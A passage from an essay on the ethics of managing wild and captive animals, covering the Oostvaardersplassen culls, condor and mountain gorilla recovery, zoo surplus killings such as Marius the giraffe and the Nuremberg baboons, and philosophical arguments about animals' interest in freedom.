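ICMO2 had pointed out that carrying capacity can mean the number of animals the food supports, the number that keeps a landscape as people want it, or the number society will tolerate. Managers had let food limit the herds. Van Geel's committee gave much more weight to the landscape and public opinion. It proposed a provisional ceiling of 1,500 grazers at the autumn count, according to *Toetsing reset grote grazers aan de Wet natuurbescherming* (2018), a legal assessment of the plan. The province adopted the committee's advice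 on 11 July 2018.

NL Times reported that the province of Flevoland would reduce the herds to about 1,100 animals by moving horses elsewhere and shooting deer. Its order to shoot the deer, *Opdracht afschot edelherten Oostvaardersplassen* (2018), cites the reserve's European conservation targets, which are for birds. DutchNews.nl's *Over half the Oostvaardersplassen deer now shot, 900 to go* (2019) reported that hunters had shot 922 of some 1,830 deer by February 2019, and that more than 12,000 people were waiting to order the meat.

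Hunters could shoot healthy deer as well as those in poor condition. People had protested because animals were starving and rangers were shooting them, and the protests led to this policy. ICMO had avoided it in 2006, partly out of respect for public opinion.

The herds still number about 1,100 under a management plan that runs until 2027, according to Ottburg, Lammertsma and colleagues (2025) in *Wetenschappelijke review beleidskader Oostvaardersplassen*. The reviewers conclude that managers have acted on every aspect of the grazers' welfare that the policy covers, including food, shelter and freedom to behave naturally. Staff have planted about 5,000 trees and 10,000 shrubs behind fences that keep the grazers out. Birds have begun to return to the grazed land, but nine breeding species still fall short of their targets. The reviewers think it is too early to judge the ecological results,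 because much of the work is recent and managers raised the water level in the marsh only in October 2025.

### Whether anyone had left the animals alone

Leaving the reserve alone also harmed its birds. ICMO2 found that 17 of 33 bird species were declining there while holding steady or increasing elsewhere. Most of the declining species depended on water or reeds, and ICMO2 attributed the declines more to the managers' failure to vary the water level than to grazing. The Rewilding Institute's essay *The Oostvaardersplassen* makes a similar point about the decision to bring in grazers. Any choice would have harmed some animals, because managers who let trees and scrub spread would knowingly have let many wetland birds lose their habitat.

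ICMO2 was inconsistent about the fence. It argued that the fence had no direct ethical consequences, because animals in a larger reserve would also multiply until food ran short. But in an appendix it said that managers should deal with starvation caused by animals being unable to migrate. The appendix is more convincing. A prisoner who goes hungry has a claim on the jailer even if people outside are hungry too. And although a larger reserve would eventually fill up, a deer that can walk to a wood in February may survive that winter.

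### Sovereignty for wild animals

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka make the best philosophical case for leaving wild animals alone. They argue that wild animals can generally find food, avoid danger and raise young without people. Communities that can run their own lives on their own territory have a strong interest in doing so, and outsiders who take over wrong them, much as colonial powers wronged the peoples they ruled. Humans therefore owe wild animals something like sovereignty. People may still help in ways that preserve the animals' independence, but ordinary hunger and predation do not justify taking over.

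The reserve fits this theory badly, although the theory seems at first to support Staatsbosbeheer's policy. The cattle and horses came from domesticated stock, and Donaldson and Kymlicka treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens, to whom people owe active care. ICMO2 placed all three species between wild and domesticated. The deer are the best candidates for sovereignty, but people brought them to the reserve too, and a fence kept them from moving elsewhere, which is the main way deer cope with a bad winter. During the winter of 2017 to 2018, 13 deer and one cow or bull got out, and all 14 were shot outside the reserve.

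So respecting the animals' sovereignty would have meant giving them a way out more than it meant keeping rangers from intervening. The government had planned a corridor linking the reserve to the Horsterwold, a nearby forest, and eventually to the Veluwe, a much larger natural area. By the end of 2010 the authorities had bought 60% of the land for the first stage, but the national government dropped the plan in 2011. Donaldson and Kymlicka could accept some hunger among deer that were free to leave. Their argument points towards more help for animals inside the fence, because the keeper had taken away the animals' own means of coping.

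### The case for intervening

Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, rejects the comparison with sovereign peoples. Many wild animals produce large numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, often painfully. He argues that if nearly all the children in a human country starved, outsiders would call it a failed state and have reason to help. Kyle Johannsen, in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2021), also argues that people have a duty to reduce suffering in nature, but he wants much more research first because large interventions could do more harm than good.

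Horta's point about the young applies more to the reserve's frogs, fish and insects than to its deer, which usually have one calf a year and care for it. Ottburg and colleagues found that nobody systematically monitors the smaller animals. The protests were about the large grazers.

Johannsen's worry about ignorance, though, applies less to the grazers than to almost any other wild animals. Staff counted them from a helicopter, watched them daily in winter and could often predict which would die. ICMO2 nevertheless held that animals could go hungry and still have good welfare, as long as they could respond to hunger appropriately. Horta would have good reason to object, since a deer that responds appropriately but starves anyway still suffers.

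Lasting relief from hunger requires fewer animals. Contraception could reduce numbers without killing, as in South Africa's smaller elephant reserves, but ICMO2 rejected it because of the stress of capture, the disruption to social life and a cost that could exceed €1,000 per animal per year. If half of the present 1,100 grazers are female, treating every female could cost more than €550,000 a year. The population ceiling spares many animals a hungry winter, but as in Kruger, managers can maintain it only by removing healthy animals every year.

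## California condors and mountain gorillas: recovery under close management

The managers of Kruger and the Oostvaardersplassen had more animals than they thought the land could support. California condors and mountain gorillas came close to extinction, so conservationists have spent decades trying to keep nearly every individual alive. They have increased both populations, but only by catching, tagging, following and treating animals they want to be wild.

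### Catching the last wild condors

The California condor is a vulture with a wingspan of almost three metres. It lives for decades and breeds very slowly, so a population cannot quickly replace adults that die. By 1982 hardly any remained. The Peregrine Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the low point at 22 birds, while *Reducing Lead on the Landscape*, a study of hunters' choice of ammunition, gives 23 in the wild that year.

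American wildlife officials decided to catch every remaining wild condor and breed the species in zoos. They caught the last one in 1987. According to *Effectiveness of Action to Reduce Exposure of Free-Ranging California Condors*, that brought the captive population to 27.

Some conservationists had fought the plan. The best known was David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, who held that a condor was inseparable from the land it flew over and that a caged one was hardly a condor. He wanted people to protect the birds' habitat and remove the dangers in it. If that failed, he and his allies thought the species should be allowed to die out in the wild. They also feared that once the birds were safe in zoos, nobody would protect the land.

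Both sides cared about condors but valued different things. The officials wanted to save the species and were willing to take away every living condor's freedom to do it. Brower valued the birds' wild way of life, which would end immediately with captivity and a little later with extinction. Neither side argued mainly from the welfare of the individual birds, which would be safer in a zoo but could no longer fly where they liked.

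The recovery that followed counts against letting the species die out. Managers began releasing condors in 1992, and free-flying flocks now live in California, in Arizona and Utah, in Baja California, Mexico, and in the Pacific Northwest. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *2025 California Condor Population Status* (2026) counts 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 of them wild. BenitoLink, a local news site, reported a slightly lower count in 2026, with 381 wild birds out of 596. None of these birds would exist if the last 27 had died without breeding. A free population might have recovered by itself, but it had been shrinking for years and people had not removed the causes.

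Brower was right to worry about those causes, though. The wild flocks still cannot sustain themselves. Between 2023 and 2025, the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded 50 chicks that fledged from wild nests and 123 deaths of wild condors. Even excluding deaths from a bird flu outbreak, about two condors died for every chick that fledged. Managers made up the difference by releasing 129 captive birds. Breeding them requires a permanent captive flock, which stood at 215 at the end of 2025 and included some birds that will never be fit for release.

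### Trapping birds because of hunters' bullets

Lead kills more condors than anything else. Since 1992 it has caused 161 confirmed deaths in the wild, half of the deaths with a known cause. The lead comes from ammunition. Hunters usually gut a deer or pig where it falls and leave the guts behind, with bullet fragments in them. Ranchers who shoot pigs or ground squirrels as pests may leave the whole carcass. Condors eat only dead animals, and a few contaminated meals can poison them.

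*Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach* (Bakker, Doak and colleagues, 2026) describes how managers deal with lead poisoning in California. Every free-flying condor wears a numbered wing tag, and most carry transmitters. Biologists look for each bird nearly every day. Once or twice a year they lure the flock to carcasses, try to catch every bird, and test their blood for lead. They send badly poisoned birds to a zoo, where vets can give them a chelating drug, which binds to the lead so that the body can excrete it.

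About a fifth of the birds caught at the twice-yearly checks have needed treatment, according to *Lead toxicosis of captive vultures*. The usual drug can harm kidneys that lead has already damaged, and the injections can be painful. A long stay in captivity for treatment can also break up a breeding pair or cause the birds to lose their nesting territory.

In 2012 a team led by the toxicologist Myra Finkelstein concluded that the condor's apparent recovery rested entirely on this kind of management. Bakker and colleagues, whose team includes Finkelstein, now have data up to 2023 that point the same way. Leaving out releases from captivity, they put the yearly growth factor of the California population at 0.971, meaning that each year's population is 97.1% of the last. At the end of 2025 that population was 216 birds. If releases stopped and the factor stayed the same:

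- after one year, 216 × 0.971 ≈ 210 birds would remain
- after ten years, 216 × 0.971¹⁰ ≈ 161
- after about 24 years, half the original number

This calculation is optimistic because the 0.971 comes from years when managers were feeding, trapping and treating the birds. Without that help, the decline would be faster.

The flock in Baja California suggests how condors would do without lead. Bakker and colleagues compared lead levels in the flocks' feathers, which record exposure over a longer period than blood samples. More than half of the California birds had at some point reached a level associated with ill health, compared with fewer than 7% in Baja. Almost no condors in Baja have died of lead poisoning, and that flock would grow by 1.7% a year without releases. Baja has only 53 birds, and the two places differ in other ways, but lead is such a common cause of death in California that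 it probably explains most of the gap.

Condors undergo much of this handling because people hunt with lead ammunition. The birds can't detect the bullet fragments and so can't avoid them, but hunters could buy copper bullets instead. Too few have done so, and the blood tests and weeks in treatment pens partly make up for that. The biologists who trap the condors are not to blame, since they cannot make anyone change ammunition. But if the keeper is taken to be the whole society that protects condors, it has found it easier to control the birds than its own members, and the birds bear part of the burden.

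### Did restraining people work?

California has also tried to restrain people. In 2008 it banned lead ammunition for most hunting within the condor's range, and by 2019 it had extended the ban to shooting any wildlife anywhere in the state. No other state has done this. Yet condors in California had more lead in their blood after the bans than before, and more of them died of lead poisoning, so a critic could reasonably have concluded that the bans had failed.

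Bakker and colleagues think that the bans worked but that two other changes hid their effect. They had 3,179 blood samples and nearly a million daily observations of individual condors, so they could check what each bird had been doing before each test.

The condors had become wilder. Over the study, the time they spent feeding at the lead-free carcasses that managers put out fell by 85% in the southern flock and 52% in the central flock. The food they found for themselves could contain lead. This change in behaviour accounted for essentially all of the rise in lead in the southern flock, while most of the rise in the central flock was associated with the shooting of wild pigs. Once the team adjusted for condor behaviour and hunting, lead levels were lower after the bans in both flocks. The team also estimates that if nobody had handed out lead-free ammunition and talked to hunters, a condor's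 chance of surviving the 56 days around the peak of the deer season would have been about 1 to 5% lower.

These are statistical estimates that depend on the model. Nobody recorded which hunters obeyed the law, and there were no reliable figures on pig culling before 2017, so the idea that illegal lead in culled pigs drives the recent rise is only a plausible guess. An average bird in the central flock ate an estimated 3.8 contaminated meals a year before 2008 and 9.4 after 2019. Fewer than ten such meals a year are enough to keep the species dependent on people, so a ban has to work almost perfectly before managers can stop trapping.

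The programme was set up to produce condors that range widely and find their own food, but in the southern flock those birds swallow the most lead, which makes it hard to keep them both safe and free. A manager who cared only about keeping each condor alive would have a reason to discourage it from leaving the feeding station. The managers have accepted more poisoning in order to have wilder birds, and they trap the birds to limit the harm.

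Condors also face dangers that don't come from hunters. In 2023 bird flu killed 21 of them in Arizona and Utah, out of a flock of little more than a hundred, and managers there released no birds that year. The US Department of Agriculture approved emergency vaccination of condors in May 2023, and the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded no flu deaths in 2024 or 2025. That doesn't prove the vaccine worked, since outbreaks also end by themselves. Vaccinating a condor requires catching it, so managers would still have some reason to handle the birds even if all the lead were gone.

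### Gorillas with daily guards

Mountain gorillas never left the wild. They live in two forests in central Africa: the Virunga Massif, a chain of volcanoes where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the Bwindi area to the north. The Virunga population fell to 254 in 1981 as people cleared forest and poached. Poachers there mostly set snares for antelope, but the snares also catch gorillas. People have also killed gorillas to take their infants and sell them as pets.

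Conservationists responded partly by *habituating* gorillas, which means visiting a group repeatedly without harming it until the animals behave normally with people nearby. Researchers started this in 1967, and tourism expanded it. Guards stay with each habituated group all day, and vets treat its members in the forest for injuries or illnesses they think could be fatal.

Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, compared habituated gorillas with unhabituated ones in the same forest between 1967 and 2008. Patrols protected both groups, with more than 20 times as many staff per square kilometre as the global average for protected areas. The habituated gorillas also had daily human company and medical care, so the comparison tested whether these made a difference beyond intensive patrolling.

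Simply counting the habituated gorillas would have exaggerated their growth, because people habituated another 122 during the study and some animals moved between groups. To correct for this, the team added gorillas to the first count as they joined the habituated groups from outside, subtracted those that left, and found the constant monthly growth rate that would produce the final count of 339. That rate was equivalent to 4.1% a year, while the unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year. At these rates, 100 habituated gorillas would become about 149 in ten years, and 100 unhabituated gorillas would become about 93.

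To see how much of this was due to the vets, Robbins and colleagues took the 112 treatments on record and assumed that every treated gorilla would otherwise have died. The yearly growth rates are then:

- habituated gorillas, as observed: 4.1%
- habituated gorillas without vets: 2.2%
- unhabituated gorillas: −0.7%

The gap is 4.1 + 0.7 = 4.8 percentage points. Vets account for 4.1 − 2.2 = 1.9 of these, or about 40%. This is an upper limit, since some of the treated gorillas would have recovered anyway. Under a different model that assumed only half of them would have died, the estimated effect of the vets was about half as large.

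Robbins and colleagues attribute the other 60% or more mainly to the guards, who keep poachers away. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations. Females did not breed better where food was denser or groups were smaller, and chance differences in births and deaths would shift the growth rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. The inference is reasonable but weaker than the figure for the vets, because the habituated groups were not chosen at random. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns*, a later study of parasites, reports that growth also varies with the type of vegetation across the Virungas, but that almost all of it has come from the habituated groups.

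As with condors, much of the treatment is for harm that people cause. Of the 112 treatments, 42 were for snare wounds, and all but one of those gorillas survived. But rangers in the Virungas also try to prevent these injuries by removing more than 1,500 snares a year.

### What the gorillas pay

A habituated gorilla lives without an enclosure and chooses its own food and companions, so in that respect it is much freer than a captive condor. But it loses its fear of people, which helps protect gorillas from people with guns. People killed 26 habituated gorillas during the study, and militias shot 15 of those. A group that no longer runs from strangers needs continued guarding, so habituation creates part of the need for the protection it provides.

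Habituation also exposes gorillas to human germs. Vets monitored 17 outbreaks of respiratory disease among the habituated groups, affecting more than 245 animals, and 16 gorillas died of such disease. Nobody knows how many of the infections came from people. Robbins and colleagues recommended leaving some groups unhabituated, even though their own results showed those groups in decline, because a single epidemic could otherwise reach every group.

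Visitors are supposed to stay at least seven metres away, which is hard in thick forest and harder when money is at stake. allAfrica's *Uganda* reports that a recent assessment of gorilla tourism in Uganda and Rwanda found weak enforcement of the rules, unregulated tipping, and attempts to herd gorillas towards places convenient for tourists. Tourism pays for the guards, so the gorillas' keepers cannot easily give it up. In 2008, nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated groups in Rwanda and brought its park service about $8 million. But herding does nothing for the gorillas and would be hard to defend as care.

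As the gorillas have recovered, they have run short of space. Dense human settlement surrounds both forests and leaves almost no room for either population to spread, according to *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*. Farmland limits the gorillas much as a fence limits Kruger's elephants. In some areas, encounters between gorilla groups, which can kill adult males and infants, have become up to six times as frequent, according to *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*.

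*Population dynamics of western gorillas at Mbeli Bai* summarizes what happened as groups in one part of the Virungas became more crowded: seven adult males died and infanticide rose five-fold, which accounted for more than half of the slowdown in population growth. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) reports three cases of whole groups attacking males from outside. Observers had never seen this in gorillas until about a quarter of the population lived in large groups with at least three males.

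Robbins and colleagues had found no sign that gorillas were short of food, so they seem to be reaching a social limit before a nutritional one. Gorillas in the Virungas kill one another while food is still plentiful, whereas animals at the Oostvaardersplassen starved when the herds outgrew the reserve. Managers could respond by finding more land, moving animals or letting the fights limit the population. Finding more land would mean moving farmers in a region with up to 820 people per square kilometre.

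When Uganda made Bwindi and neighbouring Mgahinga national parks in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived and gathered food in these forests for generations. Most received neither land nor compensation. With the condors, people avoided some restrictions on themselves by putting the burden on the animals. In Uganda, the state did restrict people, but it placed the heaviest burden on a small, poor group that had done much less to destroy the forest than the farmers who cleared it. Communities near the parks now get a share of tourism revenue, as an official told Xinhua in *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), but this does not restore the Batwa's home.

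### The latest gorilla count

The most recent complete figures come from a survey of the Virungas in 2015 and 2016 and one of the Bwindi area in 2018. Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population* gives 604 gorillas in the Virungas and 459 in the Bwindi area, a total of 1,063. The true total was probably a little higher, since the parasite study cites an estimate of 639 to 669 for the Virungas.

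A new census of the Bwindi area began in 2025, and the International Gorilla Conservation Programme (2025) promised results in 2026. At the start of October 2026, Xinhua quoted a Ugandan wildlife official saying that preliminary data showed growth, but the final number was not yet out.

Mountain gorillas have increased in number, but their population has not yet recovered. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, now also scores how far a species has returned to healthy numbers and its natural role across its former range. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports a score of 25% for mountain gorillas, which puts them in the category "Largely Depleted". The assessors expect that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

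### Species that cannot be left alone

Biologists call a species *conservation-reliant* if it would decline again once people stopped managing it. Goble, Wiens and colleagues distinguish managing the population, as when zoos release condors, from managing the threats to it, as when rangers remove snares, in *Conservation-Reliant Species* (2012). They consider a species conservation-reliant when people can manage the threats to it but not eliminate them.

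The phrase "cannot eliminate" covers very different situations. People could eliminate lead ammunition, and nothing about condors or deer hunting prevents it. Making room for many more gorillas would be far harder, because families live and farm on the land. Disease will remain a threat whatever anyone does. A keeper has a better excuse for permanent control when the threat is disease than when its own conduct makes the control necessary, as with lead ammunition.

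Condors and mountain gorillas receive unusually devoted care, but many other endangered species also depend on people. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) estimated that 84% of the species listed under the US Endangered Species Act are conservation-reliant, meaning they will need continuing, long-term management. Goble and colleagues give the same percentage for listed species with recovery plans. The figure includes species that need much milder help than condors do, and many will never be treated by a vet. The estimate is an expert judgement about the future, and it could prove too pessimistic for some species if new laws or methods emerge.

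Scott and colleagues warned that if species elsewhere are similar, the task would be financially, logistically and politically overwhelming, and managers would have to decide which species to help first. The intensive care that saved the gorillas makes that choice harder. As Robbins and colleagues acknowledge, money spent on one species can't be spent on others, and some of those may die out without anyone deciding to let them.

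## Zoos: captivity, surplus animals and the interest in freedom

On 9 February 2014, staff at Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy two-year-old giraffe called Marius. They dissected him in front of visitors and fed him to the zoo's lions, tigers and polar bears. Some people sent the staff death threats. The zoo had turned down several offers to adopt Marius. Bengt Holst, its scientific director, said Marius's genes were already too common among captive giraffes, and that breeding from him at another zoo could lead to inbreeding.

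Kruger's managers shot elephants to protect other species, whereas Copenhagen Zoo killed the giraffe Marius for the benefit of the captive giraffe population, which had limited room and in which his genes were already common.

### How a breeding programme ranks its animals

Zoo populations are small, and in a small population relatives end up mating and rare gene variants disappear by chance. Zoos in a region therefore manage all their animals of one species as a single population. A coordinator keeps a family tree of the whole population and recommends which animals should breed, with whom, and in which zoo.

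The usual measure of an animal's genetic value is its *mean kinship*, which Jonathan Ballou and Robert Lacy developed in the 1990s. The kinship between two animals is the chance that a copy of a gene picked at random from one and a copy picked from the other both descend from the same ancestral copy. Without inbreeding, it is 1/4 for a parent and its offspring, 1/8 for half-siblings, and 1/2 for an animal with itself. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with all N living members of the population, including itself:

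mean kinship of animal i = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Here f₁ is its kinship with the first animal, f₂ with the second, and so on. Take a population of 100 giraffes. One young male has two living parents and 20 living half-siblings, and another has no living relatives:

- first giraffe: (1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 20 × 1/8) / 100 = 0.035
- second giraffe: (1/2) / 100 = 0.005

The coordinator would much rather breed from the second giraffe, because his genes will probably disappear if he has no young, while the first giraffe's genes are safe in his relatives. The measure does not include health or temperament, and an animal's rank improves when its relatives die.

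Breeding programmes also produce more animals than they can use. Roughly half of calves are male, but a herd of hoofed animals usually needs only one breeding male. Zoos can't choose the size or sex of a litter, and they have removed most of what kills young animals in the wild.

### Killing offspring or preventing births

In a population of steady size, the number of animals equals the number of births a year multiplied by the average lifespan. If zoos have 100 places for a species and the animals live 10 years on average, there is room for 10 births a year. If better care raises the average to 20 years, there is room for only 5. Zoos that still want 10 births a year must find more places, send animals elsewhere, or kill enough animals to bring the average lifespan back down to 10 years.

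Copenhagen Zoo lets its animals breed and kills the young it can't place. The zoo argues that mating and raising young are a large part of a giraffe's life, which contraception would take away. But a giraffe that is never conceived loses nothing, while Marius lost perhaps twenty years of life. The policy improves the parents' lives, but the offspring that are killed lose far more than the parents gain. The policy would be hard to defend if the zoo's aim were to care for each giraffe as an individual.

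The policy makes more sense if the zoo cares mainly about the population. *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 1970 to 2023 for 774 mammal populations, 361 in North America and 413 in Europe. Among populations that still existed in 2023, the share of seniors, meaning animals past the age at which fertility declines, was rising in 40% of the North American and 63% of the European ones. The share of breeding females was falling in 49% and 68% respectively. Even among the populations that zoos labelled high priority, breeding was declining in more than three-quarters.

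An old population is fragile because females who have gone years without breeding often can't start again. If disease or bad luck kills some animals, few of the rest can replace them. Most of these populations also have fewer than 150 animals.

Meireles and colleagues recommend "controlled mortality", in which zoos let animals breed and humanely kill some of them. Not every zoo would have to do this, as long as enough did and the others supported them. They point out that zoos already feed their predators meat from killed animals, so feeding a surplus antelope to a lion need not increase the total number of deaths.

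Some of this ageing is normal, because a growing population has more young than a stable one. But the trend has lasted half a century without levelling off, and the fall in breeding is hard to dismiss. The remedy is more open to dispute. All but one of the study's authors work for zoos or are closely involved with them, and the data did not include causes of death or how much room each species had. The Sunday Guardian's *Targeted killings needed to limit ageing zoo populations, study warns* reports that Marcus Clauss, who led the team, told the news agency dpa that killing would probably be unnecessary if he could keep building enclosures. Zoos could also make room by keeping fewer species. Meireles and colleagues object that this would mean abandoning one species after another while more species become threatened in the wild.

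### The Nuremberg baboons

On 29 July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 of its 43 Guinea baboons, a West African species. According to the zoo's *Baboon Population Management*, it did so because the group had outgrown an enclosure designed for 25 adults, and the crowded baboons were biting one another more often than wild baboons do. The group had included 38 adults, 13 over the limit. All 12 baboons killed were adults, which left 26 adults and five young.

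The zoo had looked for alternatives since 2011, but only two other zoos had taken any baboons, 16 in all. Europe's one large rescue centre for primates had a waiting list. Campaigners suggested a Welsh sanctuary, but it never answered the zoo's questions about its enclosures, and its director called the questions insulting. Contraceptives that should have been temporary left females permanently infertile, so the zoo stopped using them in 2018. The zoo could not release the baboons in West Africa because it knew of no safe, suitable place for them.

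Staff examined the females under gas anaesthetic to make sure none was pregnant. Two baboons died under the gas, and the zoo could not explain why. The zoo had the baboons shot in transport crates because drugs would have made the meat unsafe for its lions and tigers. It later reported that the remaining group was calmer.

Seven activists climbed over the zoo's wall on the day of the killing, and one glued her hands to the ground, according to PBS's *German zoo faces protests after killing 12 healthy baboons*. Shelton (2025) reported in *Outcry in Germany as zoo kills 12 baboons* that animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint. German law forbids killing a vertebrate without "reasonable cause". The zoo and the city authorities concluded that managing a population is a reasonable cause, but the zoo conceded that a court might have to decide.

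In the German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing*, critics argue that a zoo remains responsible for the animals it has bred even when they become inconvenient. They also reject the conservation argument, because a reserve population is of little use if it can only ever live in zoos. Doctors Against Animal Experiments' *Heads to be used for “scientific purposes”* compares the baboons to the mice that laboratories breed and then kill as surplus.

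The zoo has a reasonable conservation argument for keeping a reserve population. Only 278 Guinea baboons live in the ten European zoos that belong to the main zoo association, the wild population may have fallen by a fifth in 30 years, and nobody can start a reserve population after the last wild animals have gone. The condor programme shows that this approach can work, though American officials were able to release condors five years after catching the last wild one. Nuremberg's baboons are kept in case the wild population is lost, which may never happen, and returning them to the wild may never be possible.

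The zoo's answer about births is weaker. It explains that sterilizing all the baboons would end the group, but sterilizing some of the females would only have slowed the group's growth. The zoo decided against this partly because choosing mates and rearing young matter to baboons. But the nine females it killed also lost the chance to do either, along with the rest of their lives.

### Pacing carnivores

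A lack of space can also harm the animals that zoos keep alive. Many captive carnivores pace the same route for hours, which researchers treat as a sign of poor welfare. *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (Clubb and Mason, 2003) used a database of 33 species to compare their behaviour and infant deaths in captivity with how they live in the wild. Species that range widely in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their infants. Polar bears, among the worst off, paced for about 25% of the day and lost 65% of their infants, according to a news report that NowComment reposted. Scientific American noted that a typical polar bear enclosure was a millionth the size of the smallest wild range. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

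Only half of the result has held up. Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*, collected more data but included only the 23 species with at least five animals that showed repetitive behaviour. Wide-ranging species still paced more, but their infants were no more likely to die. Researchers also tend to study animals that already have a problem, so the pacing figures measure how much time affected animals spend pacing, not how many zoo animals pace.

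Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, looked for the part of a wide-ranging life that matters. They had pacing data on 456 animals from 27 species and records of 13,518 births across 42 species. The size of a species' range explained only about 18% of the variation in pacing. A better predictor was how itinerant a species is, which they measured by dividing the distance it travels in a day by an estimate of the distance it travels in a year. For the yearly distance they treated the range as a circle and used its circumference. A circle of area A has a circumference of 2√(πA), so:

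- an animal that walks 10 km a day in a range of 1,000 km² scores 10 / 112 ≈ 0.09
- an animal that walks 7 km a day in a range of 4 km² scores 7 / 7.1 ≈ 1

In captivity, itinerant species, which see only a small part of their range each day and keep moving on to other parts, paced more and lost more of their young than species that could walk round their whole range daily. Daily walking distance alone did not predict pacing. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that itinerant species miss making decisions and finding new places, and that zoos could help by giving them more novelty, problems to solve and control over their surroundings. This is plausible, but the study compared species and did not test whether enclosures with those features reduce pacing.

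### Elephant lifespans

Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, compared 786 female elephants in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with two populations elsewhere. One was the 1,089 wild African females of Amboseli in Kenya. The other was 2,905 Asian females working for a state timber company in Myanmar. The median lifespan is the age by which half the animals have died, leaving out stillbirths and premature births:

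| | Median lifespan in zoos | Median lifespan elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| African elephants | 16.9 years (zoo-born) | 56.0 years in Amboseli, or 35.9 if deaths caused by people count |
| Asian elephants | 18.9 years (captive-born) | 41.7 years in Myanmar (captive-born) |

The zoo figure for African elephants is uncertain because the data don't give an upper limit for it. But in 2005 an adult African female in a zoo was still 2.8 times as likely to die as one in Amboseli was to die from natural causes. Among Asian elephants, 42% of first pregnancies in zoos produced a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83% in Myanmar.

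The harm to Asian elephants seemed to start early. Zoo-born females died younger than females imported from the wild, whose median age at import was about three. Moving an elephant between zoos also raised its risk of dying for the next four years. The Myanmar elephants also lived under human control and hauled timber, so captivity in general can't explain the gap. Clubb and colleagues suspected stress, obesity or both.

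Defenders of zoos replied that life in the wild is dangerous. Scientific American reported that 142 of the Amboseli elephants died from spears, gunshots or other mishaps. Those deaths are relevant if the question is where an elephant would live longest given conditions in Africa today, but even with them included, elephants in Amboseli lived longer than those in zoos.

Newer data are much more favorable to zoos. A study by the Zoological Society of London (ZSL) found that in the most recent period zoo elephants survived as well as those in Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya and those in Myanmar, and in some cases better. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* reports that the study used records of more than 3,000 elephants. The campaign group Born Free objects in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?* that the study relies on data from over 60 years ago. That misses the point of the comparison,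 which concerns recent survival. A better objection is that a long life doesn't guarantee an elephant's welfare.

### Why the findings fit together

*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits of living in zoos among mammals* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. It defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. By this measure, 84% of the species lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore.

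This finding is compatible with the carnivore and elephant studies. The comparison started at the first birthday, so it left out the infant deaths that Clubb and Mason counted, and it did not measure behaviour. A zoo may add years to a lion's life by protecting it from hunger, rivals and disease, but the lion may spend much of that time pacing.

A zoo removes some causes of death, such as predators and drought, and may add others, such as stress or too much food. Small, fast-breeding mammals die in large numbers in the wild, so protection helps them a great deal. Elephants benefit less because adults have few natural enemies and seldom die in a given year, so a zoo can do little to improve their chances of survival but can easily make them worse. Tidière and colleagues found the same pattern across the species they studied, with long-lived, slow-breeding mammals gaining least from zoos. They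 had to rely on generations in which almost every animal had died, so their figures for long-lived species reflect the zoos of several decades ago.

Tidière and colleagues themselves asked whether an animal experiences its enclosure as a restriction of its freedom or as a safe place where it can stop watching for danger, a question these studies do not address. They said that survival figures could not settle the ethics.

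### Whether captivity wrongs an animal that fares well

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that keeping an antelope in a zoo enclosure does not wrong the animal if it is healthy, has company, never paces and will die of old age. He made the case in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009) and developed it in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012).

Cochrane bases rights on interests, so a right to freedom requires a strong enough interest in freedom. People have such an interest because they set their own goals, reconsider them and try to live by them. A person locked in a comfortable house still loses something, because someone else has decided how they will live. Most animals want food, company and room to run, but they don't consider whether they should want these things. Freedom is useful to them when it gets them what they want or spares them distress. If an antelope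 in a zoo already has what it wants and isn't distressed, Cochrane thinks more freedom would add nothing to its life. He allows that great apes and a few other animals may be exceptions.

This doesn't excuse most of what zoos have done. Cochrane thinks animals have rights against suffering and, other things being equal, against being killed. On his view, the objection to keeping the pacing polar bear is that it suffers, and the objection to killing Marius is much stronger than the objection to confining him.

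One difficulty is that infants and some people with severe brain damage don't frame their own goals either. Most people accept restraining them for their own safety, but would object if a hospital shut such a patient in a pleasant room for the staff's convenience. Cochrane can reply that the patient would probably suffer in some way. But if we suppose the patient doesn't suffer, Cochrane has to accept that the confinement does the patient no wrong, or find another reason to object.

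The political philosopher Andreas Schmidt replies to Cochrane in *Why Animals Have an Interest in Freedom* (2015). He grants, for the sake of argument, that freedom is valuable to animals only as a means. Money is also only a means, but it is worth having even before we know what we will need to buy. Likewise, having many options is valuable to an animal because nobody knows in advance which will turn out to be good for it. A keeper who keeps only the options that seem useful today will sometimes remove ones that would have benefited the animal later.

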